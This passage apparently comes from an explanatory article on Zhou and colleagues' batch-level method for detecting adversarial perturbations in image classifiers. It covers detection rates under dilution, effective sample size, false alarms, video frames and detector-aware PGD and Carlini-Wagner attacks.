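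These results are for batches in which every image is attacked. Zhou and colleagues also diluted the attacks with clean images, using PGD at a cap of 8/255 and 100 reference images. The table shows how often the method raised an alarm:

| Attacked images in the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

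Two per cent of a batch of 50 is one image, and the alarm rate of 5.0% is no higher than the rate allowed for clean batches. An attacker who needs only one image to get through would therefore almost always escape detection.

Larger batches help less than you might expect, because the comparison also depends on the number of reference images. Zhou and colleagues measure the effective sample size as

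N = nm / (n + m)

where n is the number of reference images and m the size of the batch. With 100 reference images, a batch of 50 gives an N of 33 and a batch of 1,000 gives 91. No batch, however large, can bring N above 100. Halving the share of attacked images requires about four times the effective sample size for the same power, so a defender looking for rare attacks needs many more reference images as well.

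False alarms also add up. A service that receives a million images a day in batches of 50 would run 20,000 tests a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean up to 1,000 false alarms. The rate can also rise when ordinary images change. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images in the same ten classes, the two parts of the method raised false alarms on 7.8% and 9.8% of batches. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to lower the false-alarm rate to 1%, both parts still caught more than 99% of batches attacked with PGD at 4/255.

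Zhou and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by slowing down the sender, running a more resource-intensive check or calling in a human reviewer. The reviewer would not have to look at everything, but may still see nothing wrong if the noise is faint.

A single video can supply the many attacked inputs that detection needs, because its frames form a batch. Zhou and colleagues compared 40 frames from clean and attacked versions of 65 videos, using a sparse attack designed for video. They detected 81.5% of the attacked videos with no false alarms.

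### What if the attacker knows about the detector?

Gilmer and colleagues explain that it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds a detector, the defender can collect examples and learn what they have in common. But an attacker who can study the finished detector can adapt to it, and the old examples are then no longer a reliable guide to new attacks. Carlini and Wagner broke many earlier detectors this way.

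Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who knew about their detector. They changed PGD to fool the classifier and lower the detection score at the same time, with the perturbation capped at 4/255. In batches of ten images, the alarm rate fell from 100% to 81.8%. It was 99.8% in batches of 20, and the method caught every batch of 30 or more.

A similar change to the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced detection much more. Even with 50 images per batch, the method caught only 44.8% of the batches, and a rival detector that judges images one at a time caught none of the images. The attack's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.072, about a twelfth of the 0.87 that results from changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255, so they probably leave the detector much less to measure.

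Both of these attacks are dense. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a sparse attack that also tries to avoid the detector, so the near-perfect result on Sparse-PGD applies only to an attacker who ignores the detector. A sparse attack that tries to avoid it would have to fool the classifier and keep its internal outputs looking normal by changing just a few pixels, which may be harder than doing both with thousands of small changes. But it could choose among many sets of pixels, and an attacker who needs only one success can send the altered image among clean ones.
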